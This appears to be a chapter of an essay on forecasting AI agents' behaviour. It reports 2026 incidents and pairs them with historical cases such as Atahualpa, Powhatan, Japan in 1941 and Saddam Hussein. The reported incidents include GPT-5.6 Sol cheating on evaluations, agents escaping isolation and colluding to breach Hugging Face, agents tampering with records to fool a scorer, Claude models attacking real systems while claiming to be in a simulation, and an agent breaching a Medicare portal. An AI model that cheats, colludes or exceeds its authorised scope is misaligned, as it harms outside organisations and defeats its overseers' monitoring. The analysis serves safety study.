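ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number humans needed. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although it had finished commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the company looked for the reason for the low score.

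The testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings from its products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public set of games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

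OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score. But ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, Astra could also use OpenAI's features for keeping its reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

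| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, so Astra's best score there, 62.7%, is the one to compare with a rival's. The second set-up measures how well Astra plays with the features its maker designed for it, so its best score there, 99.9%, is a better guide to what Astra can do. That score is the highest of six similar ones, and its small lead over the other five may be due to chance.

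Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made the same mistake. That comparison makes Astra's score almost thirteen times Sol's. When both used the standard set-up, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

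Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI system able to finish the games might need many more actions than a person. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize hadn't selected the roughly 500 members of the public in the comparison for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show that Astra would beat the best human players. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

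### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test score is no longer a lower bound on a system's ability if the system succeeded by cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem when trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

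METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The same results can give very different success rates depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on six, solves two honestly and fails the other two. Its success rate is 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they exclude the six tasks where it cheated, and 80% if they count cheating as success.

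Each method also makes a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have found an easier way. Counting it as success assumes that finding a hidden answer shows the ability to work one out. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest estimate with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

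METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had shared. METR adds that how instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test might have produced less cheating and a clearer result. A system that recognises it is being tested may also behave differently than it would elsewhere.

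METR published this evaluation on 26 June 2026. It had learned of cases where Sol concealed misbehaviour, but was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these cases, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems without OpenAI noticing.

### The Hugging Face breach

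OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong in tests of how well several models, including Sol and a more persistent internal one, could attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another, and it had tested the isolation. It ran the models without the safeguards on its public products or the monitors that read models' written reasoning, although those monitors covered most of its internal coding agents. METR's reassurance had rested partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring, which turned out to have this gap.

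The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained control of some of its servers and copied some private data.

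OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the board on 27 June, but that the staff on duty decided not to stop the tests. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had made another board.

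The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. The people predicting an agent's behaviour may therefore lack information they need, even when others in their organisation have it.

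OpenAI had tested whether the isolation would hold, but the agents were able to pool their work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A test of one agent still gives a lower bound on what a thousand communicating agents can do, but that bound may be very low.

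Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Many of these agents looked for a way round the test, although an observer would naturally expect a system with an impossible task to try, fail and stop.

Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Others refused, and some wrote that the attack was unethical. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the board. Even an observer who knew these proportions would have had trouble predicting, before a given agent found the board, what it would do.

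### How observers misread the agents' motive

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, before the attack began, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. This casts doubt on Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test. That explanation had seemed natural, and the agents' goal did involve passing.

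According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning suggested that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, which would make any answer obtained by cheating worthless.

These motives lead to different predictions. Agents seeking answers should stop once they have them, whereas agents trying to fool a scorer should carry on and may interfere with the records it reads. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), Cotra said that the agents carried on. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts she and her colleagues studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful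 alterations. A company that guarded only its answer keys would have left those records unprotected.

The agents had also misjudged the scorer. OpenAI says its own version of the test didn't check how they found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Someone who knew this, and assumed the agents did too, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. As Dennett warned, predicting an agent from its goals can fail if the observer is wrong about what the agent knows.

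The evidence about motive has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that they relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts. They couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. In its account, published the same day, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, though it agrees that most agents already had the answer they needed. Both motives may have played a part, because the agents' aims changed as they learned more and began to help one another.

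### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had assumed, and had told the models, that the tests had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open. The models therefore didn't have to break out, and they used basic techniques to get into the organisations' systems.

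The earliest of these incidents was in April, and Anthropic found all three within a day of beginning its search on 23 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The first search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic discovered in August.

At first, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to what the models had believed. In its reasoning, Claude often described the real systems as part of a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had misunderstood its situation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

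Further experiments weakened both conclusions. In a later assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and regrets making such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. The newest model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it.

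One run had therefore been a poor guide to what the model would usually do. Reruns help researchers choose between explanations that fit the same past behaviour, because they can change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes. But reruns are simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. In its recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

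Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that such serious behaviour was possible. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. New monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught the other two main incidents but not the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted that model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

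### The Medicare portal

An agent can cause trouble even when its assigned task gives an observer little reason to expect it. In June, an agent that had been told to research public spending on medicine entered an Australian government website. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the task was part of an internal OpenAI test of the model's capability. When the agent couldn't get some of the information it was looking for, it bypassed the restrictions on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read files that weren't public, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

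Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that its models had taken actions the company "did not intend". OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research question, and predicted the kind of result it would look for but not how far it would go to find it. Predicting the outcome was not enough in this case, because the harm came from the agent's method.

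OpenAI found the incident on 11 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, and told the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts. The government's systems had not detected the access.

Documents that the government released on 23 November show that it too was slow to recognise the problem. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security problems, and staff at the responsible agency noticed the email the next day. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and at first rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

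The time between each incident and its recognition by the developer was as follows:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | Over 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About 7 months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Almost 8 weeks |

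These delays don't show that the agents were too clever to detect. Claude made no attempt to hide its actions, and nobody at Anthropic was looking for them. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved those monitors knowing what had happened, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident in time.

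### When developers anticipated trouble

Developers expected trouble in some other cases. On 7 August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the more serious of two levels in its safety framework. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

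OpenAI's caution turned out to be justified by its own criteria. But nobody can give "cannot rule out" a Brier score, because it isn't a probability. Someone who thought the chance was 5% could have used the same words as someone who thought it was 60%. A precaution can still be worthwhile at 5%, as in the earlier example, where guarding was worthwhile at any chance above 2%.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is good evidence of an improvement on that test, but a result of zero rules out less when there are fewer cases. A model that exceeded its limits 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent cases without doing so.

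A good result for one model may not apply to the next. In late September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI was right that this would have caused harm, its decision prevented the harm that would have confirmed its warning, so outsiders can't easily tell a correct warning from an excessive one.

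OpenAI made both decisions after the Hugging Face breach, when it knew much better what to look for. Anthropic also added a test with no permitted solution after its own incidents. These cases show that developers can anticipate a repeat of a known problem, but they provide little evidence about how well developers would anticipate an unfamiliar one.

### What nobody reports

News reports are a poor guide to how often AI agents behave unexpectedly, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. A developer who predicted no breach in every run would have been right 99.996% of the time, but would have taken no precautions against the breaches in those six runs.

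Even this rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs. That is about one run in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Estimating how often Claude attacks a real system when it gets the chance would require knowing how many runs had both an open internet connection and a task that encouraged the model to use it.

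The tests also lacked many of the safeguards that protect ordinary users. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure could become more than a hundred times rarer. But a low rate can still produce many incidents. If one test run in 25,000 goes wrong and safeguards reduce this to one in 2.5 million, a company with five million comparable runs a day would still average two incidents a day.

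Incidents that nobody notices are also missing from the record. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered learned of it only from Anthropic, which found out only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A developer that never searched its old transcripts would have had nothing to disclose, even if its models had done the same.

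## Historical cases of weaker powers judging stronger ones

Historians can't rerun a war under different conditions, and they know what rulers expected only from surviving records, many of them written by the winners. This makes these cases harder to study than a company's misjudgment of an AI agent, because the company can search the agent's transcripts and run it again. But the rulers had far more at stake than the students in the economic experiments, and some spent months studying the other side.

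In two of the four main cases, Atahualpa in Peru and Powhatan in Virginia each had to judge the limits of what a small party of Europeans could do. In the other two, Japan's leaders in 1941 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 knew that the United States was stronger and had to judge how long it would choose to fight.

### Atahualpa and the Spaniards

When Francisco Pizarro marched inland from the coast in 1532, Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huascar in a civil war over the Inca empire and was camped near the town of Cajamarca. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xeres, was there, and his *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* puts the Spanish force at 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers and the Inca camp at more than 30,000 men. Atahualpa was much stronger in numbers, but the Spaniards had steel weapons, horses, experience of earlier conquests, and ships that could bring reinforcements.

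Atahualpa knew a good deal about the Spaniards. Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of their commander, finished *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru* in 1571. It describes an Inca nobleman who visited the Spaniards in disguise with a basket of fruit. He later returned openly, went from man to man testing their strength, and asked them to draw their swords. He told Atahualpa that there were about 190 of them, some 90 on horseback, and that they were robbers, full of fear, who would run away when they saw the Inca army.

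Pizarro also sent a local chief to Atahualpa's camp. According to Xeres, the chief told one of Atahualpa's uncles that the horses ran like the wind and that the swords could cut a man in two. The Incas replied that the Christians were few and had only two guns, and that their horses had no armour. This was roughly correct, but Atahualpa's side had never seen what such a force could do in a crowd.

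The Inca did get one warning. When Hernando de Soto led Spanish envoys to the Inca camp, he showed off his horse, and some Inca soldiers backed away from it. Pedro Pizarro says that Atahualpa had those men put to death so that the others would stand firm. Atahualpa treated their fear as a failure of discipline, but it was also evidence of how his army might react to a cavalry charge.

That night, by the same account, Atahualpa sent 20,000 men with ropes to wait behind the Spaniards and tie them up when they fled. The next day, his spies reported that the Spaniards were hiding indoors in terror. Pedro Pizarro confirms this, and says he heard that many had wet themselves. But the Spaniards were also waiting in ambush, and when Atahualpa entered the square on his litter, they fired their guns, charged and captured him. Xeres says that the fighting lasted about half an hour and killed 2,000 of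 Atahualpa's people, and that none of them raised a weapon against a Spaniard. The spies were right that the Spaniards were afraid, but drew the wrong conclusion about what they would do.

Pedro Pizarro thought that a third of Atahualpa's army could have killed most of the Spaniards as they climbed through the mountain passes, and that Atahualpa left the passes open out of contempt for them. Later events support his view of the passes. During the Inca rebellion of 1536, the general Quizo Yupanqui trapped several Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges and destroyed them. Atahualpa's army could probably have done the same, so Atahualpa's mistake was failing to use an advantage he had.

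The chronicles disagree about who made that mistake. In Xeres's account, the captive Atahualpa says that his captains, now dead, had told him to think lightly of the Spaniards. Juan de Betanzos, a Spaniard whose wife came from Atahualpa's family, gave the opposite account in the 1550s. According to Reyna's *La chicha y Atahualpa* (2010), Betanzos has the captains urging battle while Atahualpa insists there is plenty of time and gets drunk on chicha, a maize beer. Reyna suggests that Betanzos may have been moralising about drink, since heavy ceremonial drinking was normal among the Incas and Betanzos describes it elsewhere without disapproval.

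Both versions offer an excuse. Captives may blame dead advisers, and a writer close to Atahualpa's family might prefer a drunken ruler to a foolish one. Pizarro's side also had reason to present the massacre as self-defence, and Xeres says the Incas had hidden slings and stones under their clothes. His book became the most influential of the early accounts, according to Brown University, so later histories often repeat his version. Pedro Sancho's report for Pizarro, *An Account of the Conquest of Peru*, is no more neutral. Its translator warns of its many errors and its element of self-justification.

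The accounts agree, though, that Atahualpa entered the square without preparing for an immediate attack. John Hemming, in *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970), argues that Atahualpa couldn't imagine so few men attacking such a large army, especially before the two leaders had talked. Miguel de Estete, another member of the expedition, wrote that Atahualpa later admitted planning to capture the Spaniards himself and breed their horses. If so, he saw them as a minor threat that he could deal with when he liked, and perhaps as useful. A chronicle written forty years later says that he first took them for the returning god Viracocha, but this is hard to reconcile with the contempt that Xeres records in the Inca camp.

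There is better evidence that the Spaniards looked harmless because they were few than because of what they needed. Their needs mattered more after they captured Atahualpa. He saw how badly they wanted gold and offered to fill a room with it in return for his life. He was right that they would accept, but Pedro Pizarro says the commander was also waiting for more Spaniards because he didn't dare go further with the men he had. The months spent collecting the ransom gave reinforcements time to arrive. The Spaniards took the gold and executed Atahualpa in 1533.

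### Powhatan and the English

Powhatan ruled perhaps 15,000 people in about thirty communities around Chesapeake Bay. In May 1607, 104 English colonists settled at Jamestown, on the edge of his territory. By January, only 38 were alive, and they survived largely on corn from his people.

Powhatan's people already had experience of Europeans. A Spanish ship had taken a young man from the region in 1561. He travelled to Spain and Mexico, came back with a party of Jesuit missionaries in 1570, and led an attack that killed them a few months later. Camilla Townsend uses this history in *Pocahontas and the Powhatan Dilemma* (2004) to argue that Powhatan was not naive. His people knew that Europeans had large ships and powerful weapons, and also that a small European settlement could be wiped out.

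Powhatan seems to have expected to make the English into useful subordinates. According to the colonist John Smith, who spent part of the colony's first winter as his prisoner, Powhatan offered him land and the status of a son in return for two cannons and a grindstone. The English would supply metal goods and weapons, and Powhatan would supply food, which he could withhold.

Powhatan did not assume the English were harmless. In a conversation that Smith dates to January 1609, Powhatan said many people had told him the English had come to invade his country. He asked what they would gain if they were to "destroy them that provide you food". This is the argument from dependence stated directly, but Powhatan didn't rely on it entirely, and he soon moved his capital further from the English.

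When relations broke down that autumn, he cut off their food and besieged the fort. About 60 people were still alive at Jamestown in the spring. In June 1610, the survivors boarded their ships and abandoned the colony. On the way down the river, they met a boat from a relief fleet that was bringing new settlers and a year's supplies, and they turned back.

Powhatan's judgement that the colonists couldn't feed themselves was therefore correct for three years, and acting on it brought him within days of ending the colony. But he had no way to measure how many more people and supplies England could send, or how many deaths its investors would accept before giving up. In 1616, nine years after the English arrived, he sent an adviser, Uttamatomakkin, to England. According to Smith, Uttamatomakkin tried to gather some of this information by cutting notches in a stick to count the people he saw,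 but soon gave up.

Two attacks led by his relative Opechancanough show the effect of those numbers. In 1622, his warriors killed 347 of about 1,240 colonists, or 28%. In 1644, they killed about 400, but the colony had grown to perhaps 8,000, so this was only 5%. The anthropologist Frederic Gleach interprets the first attack as an attempt to put the English back in their place, not to exterminate them. If he is right, Opechancanough also expected them to accept a smaller territory, as a defeated neighbour would, but they responded with years of war.

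Townsend argues that Powhatan had no good options, because the English had the technology and population of a much older farming society behind them. She attributes this gap to history, not to a difference in intelligence. Her argument is convincing for the long run, but it was harder to see in June 1610, when the colonists were on their way home. Earlier English settlers on Roanoke Island, to the south, had already left or disappeared, so it was reasonable in 1607 to predict that the new colony would fail too.

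We know Powhatan's reasoning only from English writers, mainly Smith, who had a high opinion of himself and changed his stories. For example, the account he published in 1608 omits the famous scene in which Powhatan's daughter Pocahontas saves him from execution. The course of the food blockade is more certain than anything Powhatan is supposed to have said about it, because several colonists described it and archaeologists have found traces of the famine.

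### Japan and America's will to fight

Japan's leaders knew how much stronger American industry was than their own. The United States produced about eleven times as much steel as Japan in 1941, and supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off sales that summer. In August, a government institute in Tokyo had young officials play the cabinet in a simulated war. They concluded that Japan would win at first, run short of resources in a long war, and lose. Participants later recalled that Tojo Hideki, then the army minister, dismissed the result, saying that real wars didn't go according to plan and giving Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 as an example.

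Japan's leaders hoped that the United States would stop fighting before American industry decided the war. Nobutaka Ike translated the records of their meetings in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). Briefing papers for a conference on 6 September 1941 described the total defeat of the United States as impossible, but suggested that the war might still end if Japanese victories in South-East Asia or a British surrender changed American public opinion. Under a plan adopted in November, Japan would seize the region's oil and other resources, build a defensive perimeter, and help Germany and Italy to defeat Britain, so that the United States would lose the will to continue.

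Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who proposed the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote in January 1941 that it should damage American morale beyond recovery. There was some evidence that Americans were reluctant to fight. They had stayed out of the European war for two years, and in August 1941 the House of Representatives had extended military service by one vote.

The attack on Pearl Harbor strengthened American resolve. Congress declared war the next day with a single vote against, and in a Gallup poll that month 97% of Americans approved. The United States fought on until Japan surrendered. Japan's leaders had expected their victories to wear down American resolve, and they gave too little weight to the possibility that a surprise attack on American territory would increase it. Their other main assumption, that Germany would win its war, was already in doubt because Soviet forces had begun to push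 the Germans back from Moscow in the week of the attack.

Japan's leaders could have ordered the attack without being confident of winning. Tojo, who became prime minister in October, warned in November that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. A leader who valued keeping the empire at 100, submitting to American demands at 10, and losing a war at 0 would choose war if the chance of success was above 10%. Jeffrey Record, in a 2009 study for the US Army War College, argues that Japan's leaders saw a choice between a war they would probably lose and a humiliating dependence on the United States.

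Japan's leaders badly misjudged American resolve, but this may have contributed less to their decision than their low opinion of the alternatives. One alternative was withdrawing from China, which the army refused to consider. Defeat also turned out to be much worse than most of them seem to have imagined. Better intelligence about American opinion might therefore not have been enough to prevent the war.

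### Saddam Hussein and American casualties

On 25 July 1990, eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein met the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the Iraqi transcript, he told her that American society "cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle". Iraq had recently fought Iran for eight years and lost well over 100,000 people.

Saddam seems to have believed this rather than to have been bluffing. American forces captured thousands of hours of recordings and millions of pages of documents when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Kevin Woods used them for *The Mother of All Battles* (2008), and later published transcripts with David Palkki and Mark Stout in *The Saddam Tapes* (2011). In private, Saddam said much the same as in public. He thought the Americans had left Vietnam because of their losses, and noted that they had withdrawn from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 servicemen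 in 1983.

Saddam Hussein expected Iraq to survive the bombing and then inflict heavy casualties when the Americans attacked on the ground. He had told an American interviewer that air power had never decided a war. In late January 1991, during the bombing, Iraqi troops occupied the Saudi town of Khafji, partly to draw the coalition into a ground battle. Coalition aircraft destroyed many of their vehicles, and Saudi and Qatari troops, with American support, soon retook the town. The main ground war began on 24 February, after more than five weeks of bombing, and lasted 100 hours. About 150 Americans died in combat during the whole war.

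The war never tested Saddam's claim about 10,000 deaths, because Iraq couldn't kill nearly that many Americans. The political scientist John Mueller concluded from American opinion polls of the period that support for the war would probably have fallen if casualties had been high. Saddam may have been right about American tolerance for casualties and still lost because he overestimated his own army. For example, if there was an 80% chance that the Americans would give up after 10,000 deaths but only a 5% chance that Iraq could kill that many, his plan had a 4% chance of working.

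Like Saddam, many American officials and outside experts had expected a bloody battle, with thousands of American deaths. They had also overestimated Iraq's army. The mistake made them too cautious, but it led Saddam to disaster.

The outcome of the 1991 war did little to correct Saddam's view of the Americans. Woods and his co-authors found that he regarded the war as a kind of victory, because thirty countries had attacked him and he was still in power. He took President Bush's decision to stop after 100 hours as a sign that the Americans had lost their nerve. But Bush had achieved his stated aim of freeing Kuwait, and his advisers feared that going on to Baghdad would break up the coalition and leave the United States governing Iraq. Senior Iraqis interviewed after the 2003 invasion said that Saddam had again doubted that the Americans would come all the way to Baghdad, and had worried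 more about a coup or an uprising. Because he misjudged why they had stopped in 1991, he also misjudged the circumstances in which they might keep going.

The recordings are unusually good evidence because Saddam made them for his own use. They are less useful for learning what his advisers thought, since disagreeing with him was dangerous. That danger also limited what he could learn from them, because advisers who fear punishment give fewer unwelcome forecasts, however many advisers a ruler employs.

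### How often the weaker side wins

Three of these four rulers lost everything they had hoped to protect, as did the successors of the fourth, Powhatan. These cases are famous because the predictions failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often weaker powers are wrong.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft collected a broader sample for *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He examined 197 wars since 1800 in which one side had far more soldiers and people than the other. The stronger side won 71% of them, but its share fell over time:

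| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 20% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% | 55% |

The stronger side won 71% of wars over two centuries. A forecaster who gave it that chance in every war after 1950, the last fifty years of that period, would have had a Brier score of about 0.32, which is worse than always saying 50%.

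Andrew Mack explained in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) why strong powers sometimes lose to weaker ones. In many of these wars, the weaker side is fighting for its survival and the stronger side is not. The stronger side therefore has less reason to accept losses, and its citizens begin to ask whether the war is worth fighting. The weaker side can win without defeating the other army if it holds out until the stronger side's politics change. If resolve depends on what each side stands to lose, as Mack argued, an observer can estimate it without guessing at national character.

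Mack's condition might have favoured Japan, but Japan removed it by attacking American territory. After Pearl Harbor, Americans no longer saw the war as a distant conflict over somebody else's colonies. Saddam met the condition better, since Kuwait was not essential to America's survival, but he had no way to prolong the war.

Arreguín-Toft thinks the choice of strategy matters more than the difference in what each side has at stake. He distinguishes direct strategies, which aim to defeat the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare, which aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used different kinds. Saddam planned to break America's will, but he tried to do it with tanks and trenches in open desert, which suited the stronger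 army.

These percentages may exaggerate how much a weak country could gain by changing its strategy. Guerrilla warfare needs a sympathetic population and places to hide, and a country that has both may do better whatever strategy it chooses. The figures also leave out every dispute in which the weaker side conceded without fighting. If weak powers mostly fight when they have some unusual advantage, their success rate in those wars will be higher than it would have been in the wars they avoided.

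In *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), T. V. Paul studied six cases of weaker states starting wars against stronger ones: Japan against Russia in 1904 and against the United States in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, Pakistan against India in 1965, Egypt against Israel in 1973, and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. In most of them, he argues, leaders knew they would lose a long war and expected a short one with limited aims. They were more likely to attack if they had a temporary military advantage, hoped for support from a great power, or faced pressure at home.

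Weaker powers that fought stronger ones had mixed results. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 but lost to the Allies in 1945. China fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea. Pakistan failed to take Kashmir, and Argentina lost the Falkland Islands within weeks. Egypt's army was in serious trouble by the end of the 1973 war, but President Sadat had mainly wanted to force negotiations, and Egypt later recovered the Sinai Peninsula through a peace treaty. Sadat had neither predicted nor needed a military victory, so it would be wrong to count his forecast as a failure because of the armies' positions.

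Paul's cases show how leaders reason when they decide to attack a stronger state. They can't show how often such reasoning leads to war, because he selected only cases in which it did. For every leader who expected a stronger opponent to accept a quick, limited defeat, several others may have considered the same idea and rejected it.

### North Vietnam's successful prediction

North Vietnam made the same kind of prediction as Saddam and was right. In 1962, its prime minister, Pham Van Dong, told the writer Bernard Fall that Americans "do not like long, inconclusive wars", and that this was going to be one. Four years later, with hundreds of thousands of American troops in the South, he told the journalist Harrison Salisbury that North Vietnam was willing to fight for up to twenty years if the Americans wanted to. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam won the war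 in 1975.

Pham Van Dong had good reasons for his forecast. The French had given up in Vietnam in 1954 after eight years, under political conditions he could compare with those in the United States. His forecast also depended on the length of the war and the rate of losses on both sides, which North Vietnam could partly control because it could often choose when to fight and when to withdraw. Saddam's forecast, by contrast, depended on the Americans attacking where and when it suited him.

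But North Vietnam's leaders were wrong about much of the war's course. According to the historian Pierre Asselin's *Hanoi's Road to the Vietnam War* (2013), the leaders who chose to escalate in late 1963 hoped to win in the South before the United States could intervene in force. American combat units arrived in March 1965. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam, expecting the population to rise up in support. No general uprising followed, and the attackers suffered heavy losses. The offensive still helped turn American opinion against the war, because the US government had been claiming that victory was near.

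A prediction of the outcome can therefore be right even when predictions of the individual steps are wrong, as in chess. Pham Van Dong's forecast was also vague enough to fit several outcomes, because it gave no date or number of casualties. About 58,000 Americans died over the many years of the war, more than five times the number that Saddam later thought they couldn't accept in one battle. If the United States had left after 5,000 deaths or after 100,000, people might have remembered the forecast as equally impressive.

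North Vietnam's success also depended on its own willingness to suffer. Mueller, in a 1980 study of the war, argued that American leaders had misjudged this. They expected bombing and heavy losses to break the North Vietnamese, but the communists accepted a death rate that few societies in modern history had tolerated. The stronger side made the worse prediction about resolve, despite having far more aircraft, analysts and money.

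### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

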